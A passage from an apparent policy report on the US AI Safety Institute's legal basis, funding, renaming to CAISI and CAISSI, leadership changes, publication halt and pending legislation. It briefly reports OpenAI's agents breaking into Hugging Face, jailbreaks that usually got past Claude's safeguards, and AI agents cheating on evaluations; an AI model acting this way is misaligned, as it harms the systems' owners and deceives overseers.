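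The title of that release credits the president's direction. The published order contains no such instruction, though Biden may well have given one privately. The release also went further than the order by giving the institute the lead in the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". Most of the specific tasks it then listed were still typical of a standards agency: helping to develop standards for testing, developing others for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for outside researchers. The institute became known for testing companies' models itself, but that work had only a slight basis in the founding texts and grew over the following year.

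### The authority in NIST's statutes

The institute's powers had to come from statutes that already applied to NIST, because a press release cannot confer legal powers. The closing provisions of Executive Order 14110 left departments' existing legal authority unchanged. They also made the whole order subject to available appropriations, since an executive order cannot authorize spending that Congress has not funded.

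NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice dated 2 November, is the best evidence of which statutes the institute relied on. It invited companies, universities and others to join a research group attached to the institute. The notice describes the project as serving the priorities of Biden's executive order, but cites only acts of Congress as its legal authority.

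One of these is NIST's founding act. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), it allows the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the agency's purposes. Its long list of permitted activities ends with a clause that allows the director to add similar ones. Another is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence bill, overriding a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to AI. Together, the two acts cover most of what the institute went on to do.

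| What the institute did | Where the permission lies |
|---|---|
| Develop tests for AI models | NIST's founding act covers methods for testing "systems"; the 2020 act covers benchmarks, safety and robustness |
| Sign agreements with developers | Both acts allow contracts, cooperative research and "other transactions", a flexible form of agreement |
| Build test environments | A 2022 amendment to the 2020 act allows testbeds that examine how AI systems fail |
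| Work with the British institute | NIST's founding act allows cooperation with foreign governments and scientific institutions |
| Advise other departments | NIST's founding act allows scientific and technical advice to government and industry |

The 2020 act allows NIST's director to "support one or more institutes" for work on trustworthy AI. The cross-reference in the U.S. Code is to a grant programme for research institutes outside the government, mostly at universities, so the phrase is not a charter for the AI safety institute, though it looks like one.

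The statutes require less than they permit. The 2020 act requires NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI, including guidelines for detecting bias in training data and applications. A British minister could drop bias from his institute's work in a speech. A commerce secretary could likewise remove it from the American institute's work, but could not lawfully relieve NIST as a whole of that duty, although an agency can meet such a duty with very little effort. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also directed NIST to continue its AI work and expand its scientific staff. No provision required NIST to test commercial models before their release or to have a safety institute.

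The 2020 act authorized $85.2 million for NIST's AI work in the 2024 financial year and $93.7 million in 2025, the last year for which it gave a figure. An authorization only approves spending in principle, and Congress has to supply the money through a separate appropriation. The institute depended on what NIST could spare until March 2024, when a spending package included its first appropriation, of up to $10 million. That was less than an eighth of the sum authorized for NIST's AI work that year.

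The third statute in the consortium notice governs cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work on a joint project. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay the partner, and the law protects the partner's trade secrets from disclosure. This suited AI developers, who could show NIST confidential material without selling it a service or submitting to an inspection, but an agreement bound only the developers that signed it.

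### Why a standards agency

The government published no account of why it chose NIST over the alternatives. The Department of Energy had supercomputers, classified laboratories and long experience with weapons, and the order gave it its own evaluation work. Homeland Security was already responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. A new agency would have needed an act of Congress to give it powers and a budget, so Raimondo could not have announced one at Bletchley.

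NIST's main advantage was that companies did not fear it. It sets measurement standards and has tested products for other parts of government for more than a century, but it does not license or fine anyone. Congress has reinforced this non-regulatory role in several provisions. The 2020 act made the AI risk framework voluntary and barred NIST from using it to require particular products. A similar provision covers NIST's cybersecurity framework, and the law also bars federal, state and local agencies from using information that companies share with NIST for that work to regulate those companies. This protection does not extend to AI evaluations, but it shows what firms had come to expect of NIST.

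When the consortium opened, NIST adviser Jacob Taylor said the agency was responsible for "helping industry understand how to manage the risks" of AI products, according to ANSI (2023), the private body that coordinates American standards. A regulator might have described the same companies as the source of the risks. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the first institutes worked so closely with industry that their impartiality could be affected, and that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. Housing the American institute inside a standards body reduced the duplication but tied a new kind of testing to an organization with established practices.

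NIST normally develops a standard by consulting everyone concerned, publishing drafts and waiting for comments, which can take years, but a developer about to release a model may give testers only a few weeks. The institute also needed people with experience building frontier models, and most of them worked for companies that paid several times the federal salary cap, which was about $192,000 for most staff in 2024. To help with recruitment, Biden's order directed the government's personnel office to consider faster appointments, outside the normal competition, for people hired to carry out the order, but this could not close the gap in pay.

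In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety the next month. That spring The Washington Post also described leaks, mould and power failures in the agency's buildings.

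### From writing guidance to testing models

In February 2024, Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser to Biden on economic policy, as the institute's first director. The U.S. Department of Commerce quoted a colleague who called Kelly a "key contributor to the design and implementation" of Biden's AI order. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the risk framework, became chief technology officer. The two appointments gave the institute both White House access and NIST experience. Having a political ally of Biden as director helped the institute in 2024 but was a weakness a year later.

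The consortium grew from about 200 members in February to roughly 280 by the autumn. NIST had admitted applicants in the order they sent complete letters of interest, and had asked for expertise in fields as different as red-teaming, psychometrics and AI fairness. The group could help draft guidelines and build support for them, but it was too large and too mixed to handle an unreleased model.

In May 2024 Raimondo published the institute's strategic vision, the nearest American equivalent to the British founding paper. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* came out as a second international summit began in Seoul. It also announced a global network of institutes that would meet near San Francisco, where the American institute had recently opened an office. The vision's three goals were to advance the science of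 AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions and communities that work on it. As part of the first goal, the institute planned to test advanced models itself. This was a clearer commitment than anything in the texts of 2023, but it was made in a strategy document that the next commerce secretary could replace.

In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models for testing, both before and after their release. The agreements also provided for joint research on risks and for the institute and its British counterpart to prepare feedback for the companies.

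The first results, published in November, came from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results for OpenAI's o1 followed in December. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with older ones. The US institute, for example, found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, against 35% for the best of the older models. The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards and found that known techniques for getting around them usually worked. They warned in both reports that the tests were preliminary and that better testing methods might reveal greater capabilities. The results were modest, but they showed that a government team could test a model in the short time before its release and publish useful findings without revealing trade secrets.

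The White House made this practice official in October 2024, in a national security memorandum on AI that Biden's order had called for. Unlike the order, the memorandum named the institute, making it the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release. The memorandum assigned classified testing to other agencies, with the Department of Energy covering nuclear and radiological risks and the National Security Agency covering cyber capabilities. In November Raimondo's department set up a taskforce, chaired by the institute, to coordinate testing among the agencies involved.

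The president had thus confirmed, a year late, a role that the institute had largely defined for itself. Within NIST, the institute remained one part of a wider programme. *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), a presentation by the agency's director that October, showed it as one of three "pillars", alongside a laboratory for more general AI research and the use of AI in NIST's own measurement work.

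### The revocation of January 2025

Trump had campaigned on a party platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order. He did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that revoked dozens of Biden's actions. NIST's page about the AI order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, now contains only a sentence recording the repeal. Three days later, Trump issued a second order directing officials to review everything done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed American dominance in AI.

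The institute stayed open after the order was revoked because its authority and funding came from NIST's statutes and appropriation. Its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order either, since they were agreements between the companies and the agency. The revocation also did not cancel the national security memorandum, although Trump ordered a separate review of all such memoranda from the Biden years.

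Biden's order named the White House AI Council and the AI Safety and Security Board, but not the institute. The council lost its legal basis the day the order was revoked. The board ended almost as quickly, when Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, but its end is less clearly tied to the revocation because some of those committees had no connection to AI. Still, Commerce's choice to found the institute under NIST's general authority seems to have protected it, whether or not anyone intended that in 2023.

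The law kept the institute from closing automatically, but the new commerce secretary could still have closed it under the January review and left NIST to meet its statutory duties in other ways. The administration gave no detailed public reason at the time for keeping it, so any political explanation involves some guesswork. It may have helped that the institute cost little, had no power to slow a company down, and had the support of large developers, which had asked Congress to make it permanent. It also tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, dangers that Republicans also took seriously. The same methods could be used on foreign models, and were later used to compare those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American rivals. Trump himself had ordered NIST in 2019 to draw up a plan for federal work on AI standards.

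Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had co-led a bipartisan task force on AI, gave a further reason at a hearing in 2026. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, he said the body had "many of the same functions" under both presidents and that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency.

The compulsory part of Biden's policy did disappear. The order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reports went to the Department of Commerce, and the developers' tests were to follow NIST's guidance, so the institute's technical work would have shaped a legal obligation. Commerce proposed a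 permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. After January 2025 the institute had only the information that companies chose to give it.

The institute also lost staff. Kelly left in early February. Later that month, press reports warned that NIST was about to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two. Much of the institute's staff was new enough to fall into this group. NIST dismissed about 70 people in March, far fewer than feared, but the threat gave specialists with industry offers a reason to leave. The institute was also absent from the AI summit in Paris in February. Reuters reported that Vice President Vance's delegation would not include its staff, three months after the institute had hosted the first meeting of the international network in San Francisco. Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not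 win the AI future.

The consortium's agreements proved a convenient way to redirect its work. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent members revised terms that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, all three of which had been on the November 2023 list. The new terms also introduced the aim of reducing "ideological bias". In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revised the scope of its research and required existing members to sign an amendment to stay, according to a NIST release (2026). NIST kept the cooperative research agreement as the legal instrument and revived the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security.

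The center has kept its testing role through two changes of name. Its current page still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, nearly the wording of Biden's memorandum. The stated risks have narrowed somewhat. Order 14110 defined the models of concern by three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. The examples of "demonstrable risks" that NIST now gives for the center don't include loss of control, though the center's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

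Officials still disagree about whether testing is the right job for NIST. At the 2026 hearing, Obernolte called the center's model evaluations essential for the regulators of individual industries. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported a permanent center but wanted it to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. Biden's 2023 order gave NIST a similar task before Commerce announced an institute.

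## The United States: changes of name and director, and White House involvement

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did so with a press statement, much as Gina Raimondo had founded it. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. However, the institute had never had the power to censor or regulate, and most of the tasks Lutnick gave the center concern national security.

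### Three mandates compared

Raimondo set out the institute's aims in her strategic vision of May 2024. Lutnick's statement replaced them with a list of six tasks. NIST repeats this list, with small edits, on its page for the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Subject | Vision, May 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | CAISSI page, autumn 2026 |
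|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry harness and secure commercial AI | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Testing | Test advanced models for potential and emerging risks | Lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Same |
| Developers | Work closely with industry | Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Same |
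| Guidance | Write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing risks | Write guidelines on security; help industry with voluntary standards, alongside NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Same, but alongside "NIST staff" |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess rivals' capabilities, the spread of foreign systems, hidden back doors and foreign influence | Same |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; secure US dominance of AI standards | Same |

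Lutnick kept the institute's way of working, and the center stayed inside NIST. Developers still share their models voluntarily, and the center still tests for the dangers that most concerned the institute in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed agreements under Biden, continued to work with the center.

The new center no longer had safety as a general purpose. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the institute's 2024 vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Lutnick also called the new center "pro-science", but his statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The description of the center's tasks uses "security" instead.

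The word "demonstrable" also narrowed the mandate, at least on paper. Read strictly, it discourages work on dangers that nobody has yet observed, which in 2025 many people thought included the loss of human control over AI. But the phrase "such as" leaves the list open, and the strict reading mattered less after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because it was then hard to argue that loss of control had not been demonstrated.

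Lutnick's main addition was the evaluation of foreign AI, which takes up two of the six tasks. The center is supposed to assess how capable adversaries' models are and whether they contain back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to take control. This work soon became prominent among the center's publications, which included evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

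Lutnick also changed the purpose of the center's work abroad, giving it the job of protecting American companies from other countries' rules. In 2024 Raimondo had wanted societies "that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI, and had used the institute to build an international network. Both secretaries wanted American influence over how the world governs AI, but a foreign institute has more reason to cooperate with a partner that is trying to write shared tests than with one that is trying to weaken regulation in the institute's own country.

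The 2025 change moved the institute towards standards and innovation but put national security at the centre of its work. The tests changed less than the reasons ministers and officials gave for them, as in Britain four months earlier.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The 2026 change of name had little to do with the center. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). A week later he signed an order to replace the term, which Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*, identifies as Executive Order 14434.

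The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, on websites and in other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not change existing regulations, contracts or historical papers. The newspaper linked the change to public hostility towards AI, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter controls.

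The order does not mention the center, but it plainly covered a body with "AI" in its name and on its website. NIST acted quickly. It last edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. By 12 October Reuters was calling the center CAISSI.

Officials chose a longer name than "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", which simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced. The new name puts innovation before standards and adds one letter to the old abbreviation. The center's tasks did not change. On its page for the center, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" and twice replaced the name of the Information Technology Laboratory, the division that writes much of its guidance on computing, with "NIST staff". Removing the laboratory's name could reflect a looser tie between it and the center, or merely internal tidying.

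The new name is misleading about what the center studies. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than the best human minds, but the order gives "Super Intelligence" the National AI Initiative Act of 2020's definition of artificial intelligence, which includes ordinary software. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Until Congress acts, the center's legal authority comes from statutes that use the term "artificial intelligence".

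### Two directors in three months

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *caisi director chris fall stepping down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. A June Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that some officials linked his removal to a feud between the administration and Anthropic.

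The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing onboarding when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

These accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job and whether the White House or Commerce made the decision. The reported motive comes from unnamed officials. Burns's time at Anthropic was public knowledge, so if the Post was right, either Commerce had not cleared the appointment with the White House or someone there had overlooked it. No statute sets the terms of the director's job, so the administration did not have to give a reason.

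Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term and did not come from a frontier AI company. In a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, the department credited him with the "scientific leadership" needed for America to lead the world in evaluating frontier models.

Fall resigned in July. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the resignation on the 20th, citing two unnamed sources, but a Commerce spokesperson confirmed on the record that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become acting director of the center. The reason for Fall's departure is unclear. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack a day after the report, so the center lost its full-time leader just as the need for government testing became more obvious.

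Raman already supervised the center as head of NIST. His appointment kept it under experienced leadership, but he also had to run the rest of NIST. The center still had no permanent director in November. The turnover probably made recruitment harder, since a researcher considering leaving a well-paid job could not know who would run the center a few months later or whether previous work for a particular company would count against them.

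### The executive order on frontier models

Fall's three months in the job coincided with a struggle over who in government should judge the most powerful models. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he took his concerns about the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had not usually handled AI policy day to day.

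On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' skill at cyberattacks. The secretary of War was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency. The three secretaries also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

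Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is above the threshold. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and they and the government can choose those partners together. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licence or permit for new models.

The order does not name the center. The three secretaries must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, so the center can contribute through its parent agency. But the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the order does not require him to consult NIST or the Commerce Department about that decision. The order also leaves NIST out of a new Treasury-run clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

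Biden's 2023 order had not named the institute either, but his 2024 memorandum had given it a formal role alongside the NSA. Trump's order built on the NSA's role but gave the center no equivalent recognition. According to the Journal, a national security memorandum published by the White House at about the same time also left the center out of its section on AI threats.

The order left all six tasks in Lutnick's statement in place. He had assigned the center only unclassified evaluations, so the classified process was formally separate from its work. In practice the two overlap, since both involve testing models for dangerous cyber skills and require developers to share models early. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order had set up a new group to do what the center was already doing.

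The White House said on 3 August, the first working day after the deadline, that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not publish the document, the tests or a starting date. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Reuters has reported that the center plays a role in the framework. The size of that role is unclear because the order guarantees only that the secretaries consult the head of NIST.

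### The halt to publication

The Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. Its unnamed sources said one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The center was to stop publishing while the government carried out the June order, but it could continue testing models and working with other agencies. The sources also said the White House had told the center to take down its May announcement of new agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

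A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied this, telling the newspaper that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

OpenAI and a Republican senator, Ted Budd of North Carolina, opposed the order. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the center's testing and its relationships with companies. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he accepted that the NSA had a part to play in protecting the country from attack but asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that companies and outside researchers use the center's findings, and that its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

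Three weeks later, on 17 July, the center published a report on another Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) at its launch. Its general abilities matched those of an American model released six months earlier. It was only about four months behind in cyber skills, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop software for attacks.

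So the halt was not complete. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception or relaxed it after complaints. An exception for Chinese models would fit the center's mandate, which covers foreign systems as a separate subject, and would spare American developers unwelcome publicity. But the only public evidence is one report, which is too little to establish a policy.

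The center did not return to regular publication after the White House completed its framework in August. According to the Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026), the center had stopped publishing its research. In late November, the news item on the center's page was still the four-month-old GLM-5.2 assessment. Some work became public under the new name, such as DualChem, a set of chemistry questions the center worked on with Scale AI, but the company published the results.

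The halt is good evidence that governments can redirect an institute they created by executive action. Officials restricted one of the center's main activities without changing a law, and support from OpenAI and a Republican senator did not fully restore that activity. The center lost some of its autonomy because it could no longer decide when to publish. It may have kept its reputation with developers, who can see the private results for their own models, but outside scientists have much less evidence for judging its work.

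### The export-control action against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, his administration forced a developer to restrict access to its models. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's account, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.

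Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", the safeguards. The Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. The episode does not seem to have begun with a routine evaluation at the center, though staff there may have helped examine the problem afterwards.

The center has no power to stop a company from offering a model, so the directive did not come from its own authority. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export controls. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick told the center to cooperate with that bureau, among others, but gave it none of the bureau's authority.

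CAISI's role in the talks that followed is uncertain. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick was at the center of the dispute and that his department's teams led the technical discussions. The NSA, the national cyber director, Kratsios's office and a Treasury official also took part. CAISI employed people who test safeguards for this kind of weakness, so some of them may well have been on the Commerce teams, but that is an inference from their expertise.

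The episode could still affect the center's relations with developers. NIST had always appealed to companies because it did not punish anyone. Now another bureau under the same secretary had forced two commercial models off the market over the kind of flaw the center looks for. Before handing over its next model, a developer might reasonably ask who else in the department will see the results. The British committee had a similar problem in mind when it proposed separating the AI Security Institute from a regulator. The American evaluator and enforcer are already separate bureaus, but Lutnick supervises both.

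### Officials move towards the White House

On 12 October the news website The Information reported, citing an unnamed senior Commerce official, that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to "co-manage" the center six months earlier. An unnamed White House official told the website that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to the two men. Reuters summarized the report in a story carried by CNA but could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

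If the Commerce official was right, the arrangement began in April, around the time of Burns's removal. In the June halt, Cairncross would then have been giving orders to a center that Lutnick had asked him to help run, rather than simply interfering from outside. Even so, the Journal reported that some administration officials resented his influence.

The White House official said the move was a response to poor coordination with Commerce and would bring the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. There had been coordination problems. The administration had chosen and dropped a director within days, announced agreements with three companies and then reportedly withdrawn the announcement, and given similar testing work to different agencies.

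In November the Associated Press (AP) described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports agree on the direction of change, but the AP did not confirm that three people had moved, and the former officials may have been describing only part of the same plan. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

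None of this transferred the center's legal authority. Under NIST's founding act, Lutnick and Raman remain formally responsible for the center even if its staff take instructions from elsewhere. Congress can still question Kratsios and Cairncross, since they hold posts that require Senate confirmation. But it may be harder to tell who made a particular decision when some instructions come through NIST and others informally from the White House.

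Authority over AI is also divided within the White House. Axios reported in June that Cairncross and Bessent had clashed, days after the Journal had described them as allies on the executive order. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The center's staff could therefore end up answering to the head of NIST, the commerce secretary and two White House officials, while Clayton coordinates policy above them.

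### Politicization or prominence

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the administration will politicize the center's judgements on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The White House could delay, soften or suppress an awkward finding to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this kind of work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

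The events of 2026 give these critics considerable support. If the unnamed officials are right, the White House exercised political control over the center's leadership and publications, removing a director because of where he had worked and restricting what the center could publish. Evidence of political control over its findings is lacking. No official, named or unnamed, has alleged in these reports that anyone changed a test result, and the GLM-5.2 assessment was not very reassuring for an administration that wants a long lead over China.

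There are also non-political reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on how an unreleased model carries out a cyberattack could help attackers, and developers may share more if they know that the results will stay private. These are reasons to withhold particular details, but they are less convincing as reasons to withhold every general finding about American models, including those already on sale, particularly when the center has published such findings before without giving attackers instructions.

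Others told the AP that closer ties to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. People in power may not read the tests a small unit inside a standards agency produces, even if they are excellent. Officials working beside Kratsios and Cairncross would have a better chance of influencing a decision like the one to suspend Anthropic's models. They might also have prevented the confusion in the spring, when different parts of government pursued overlapping plans.

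Britain's experience shows that an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. After Andy Burnham moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, it published a letter of advice at his request, and his government promised it more money. The British and American cases differ partly because Burnham wanted the public to hear what the institute had found. The American officials who brought the center closer had already asked it to publish less, according to the Journal's sources. Their use of the center may give it more influence inside government but make its work harder for outsiders to judge.

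It is also unclear what the administration wants the center to do. In September Trump asked AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing", and Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent firms that evaluate their safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role was left for government testing. One answer is that a company cannot replace the center with a more agreeable evaluator, though it can refuse to cooperate. If the evaluator is an outside firm, the company can limit its access or stop using it.

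The extra money had not arrived by November. The center received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" and needed to attract skilled people for limited periods of government service. The Information reported that he was already helping to manage the center by then. However, only Congress can approve a larger budget.

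## Bills to give the US center a statute

Congress has funded the center since 2024 but has never passed an act that creates it. Members of both parties first tried to pass one under President Biden. In April 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized the AI Safety Institute under that name. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July. In September the House Science Committee approved a bill that already avoided the word "safety" and called the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

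Because the Senate bill did not pass, Howard Lutnick could rename the institute five months later without an act of Congress. The sponsors then changed their bill to match his decision and reintroduced it in February 2026. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026), the new version reflects President Trump's AI plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center.

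### The 2026 texts and how they are related

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) is mainly about standards. It would put the center in NIST, with a mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its 17 functions include cataloguing test methods, developing ways to label synthetic content and keeping a list of occupations that need more AI training. The center could assess systems using public or volunteered information, but the bill does not list testing unreleased models for national-security risks as a separate function. The bill's approach is close to the focus on standards that Kratsios wanted.

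The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026), a House bill sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, gives more weight to testing. As drafted in mid-June, it would have the center's director sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The evaluations could be classified, whereas Lutnick's 2025 mandate covers only unclassified ones. The director would also decide which models count as "covered frontier systems". Trump's order on frontier models, signed two weeks before the draft, gave a similar decision to the head of the NSA.

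Obernolte was also working on a much larger package with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June they released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft, which was 269 pages long according to the news syndication site ArcaMax, combined a statute for the center with new rules for developers, a temporary bar on some state AI laws, and programmes for workers and research. The center would license private auditors to examine the largest developers, review the auditors' findings and refer violations to the attorney general.

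The two sponsors then split up the package. H.R. 9363, introduced on 18 June, overlaps with much of the draft's section on the center and would go in the same place in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In July, the rules for developers became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes that bill as the legislative text for one part of the draft.

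The FRONTIER Act does not mention the center. It puts an under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of licensing auditors. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the largest would also need a licensed organization to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to about 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. Under the bill, if the June action against Anthropic had rested on such a risk, the Commerce Department would have had to use this procedure instead of export controls.

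If Congress passed both House bills, the center would test models by agreement while a separate office regulated developers. Liam Byrne's committee proposed a similar division for Britain, but in the American version the commerce secretary would appoint both heads.

The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) also has a section on the center. The four texts already described show the main choices.

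| Clause | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, in NIST | Center for AI Security and Innovation, in NIST | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; location left open | No center |
| Head | NIST's director; no separate head named | Director appointed by the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST | Director appointed by the commerce secretary | Under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary |
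| Limits on dismissal | None | None | None | None |
| Testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary testing by the center; compulsory private audits | Compulsory private audits and assessments |
| Publication | Guidance; may release aggregated data | Must publish guidance; may publish evaluations | Must publish summaries of audit findings | Developers must publish redacted audit reports |
| Money authorized | None in the section on the center | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | None; fees cover the cost of registering developers |
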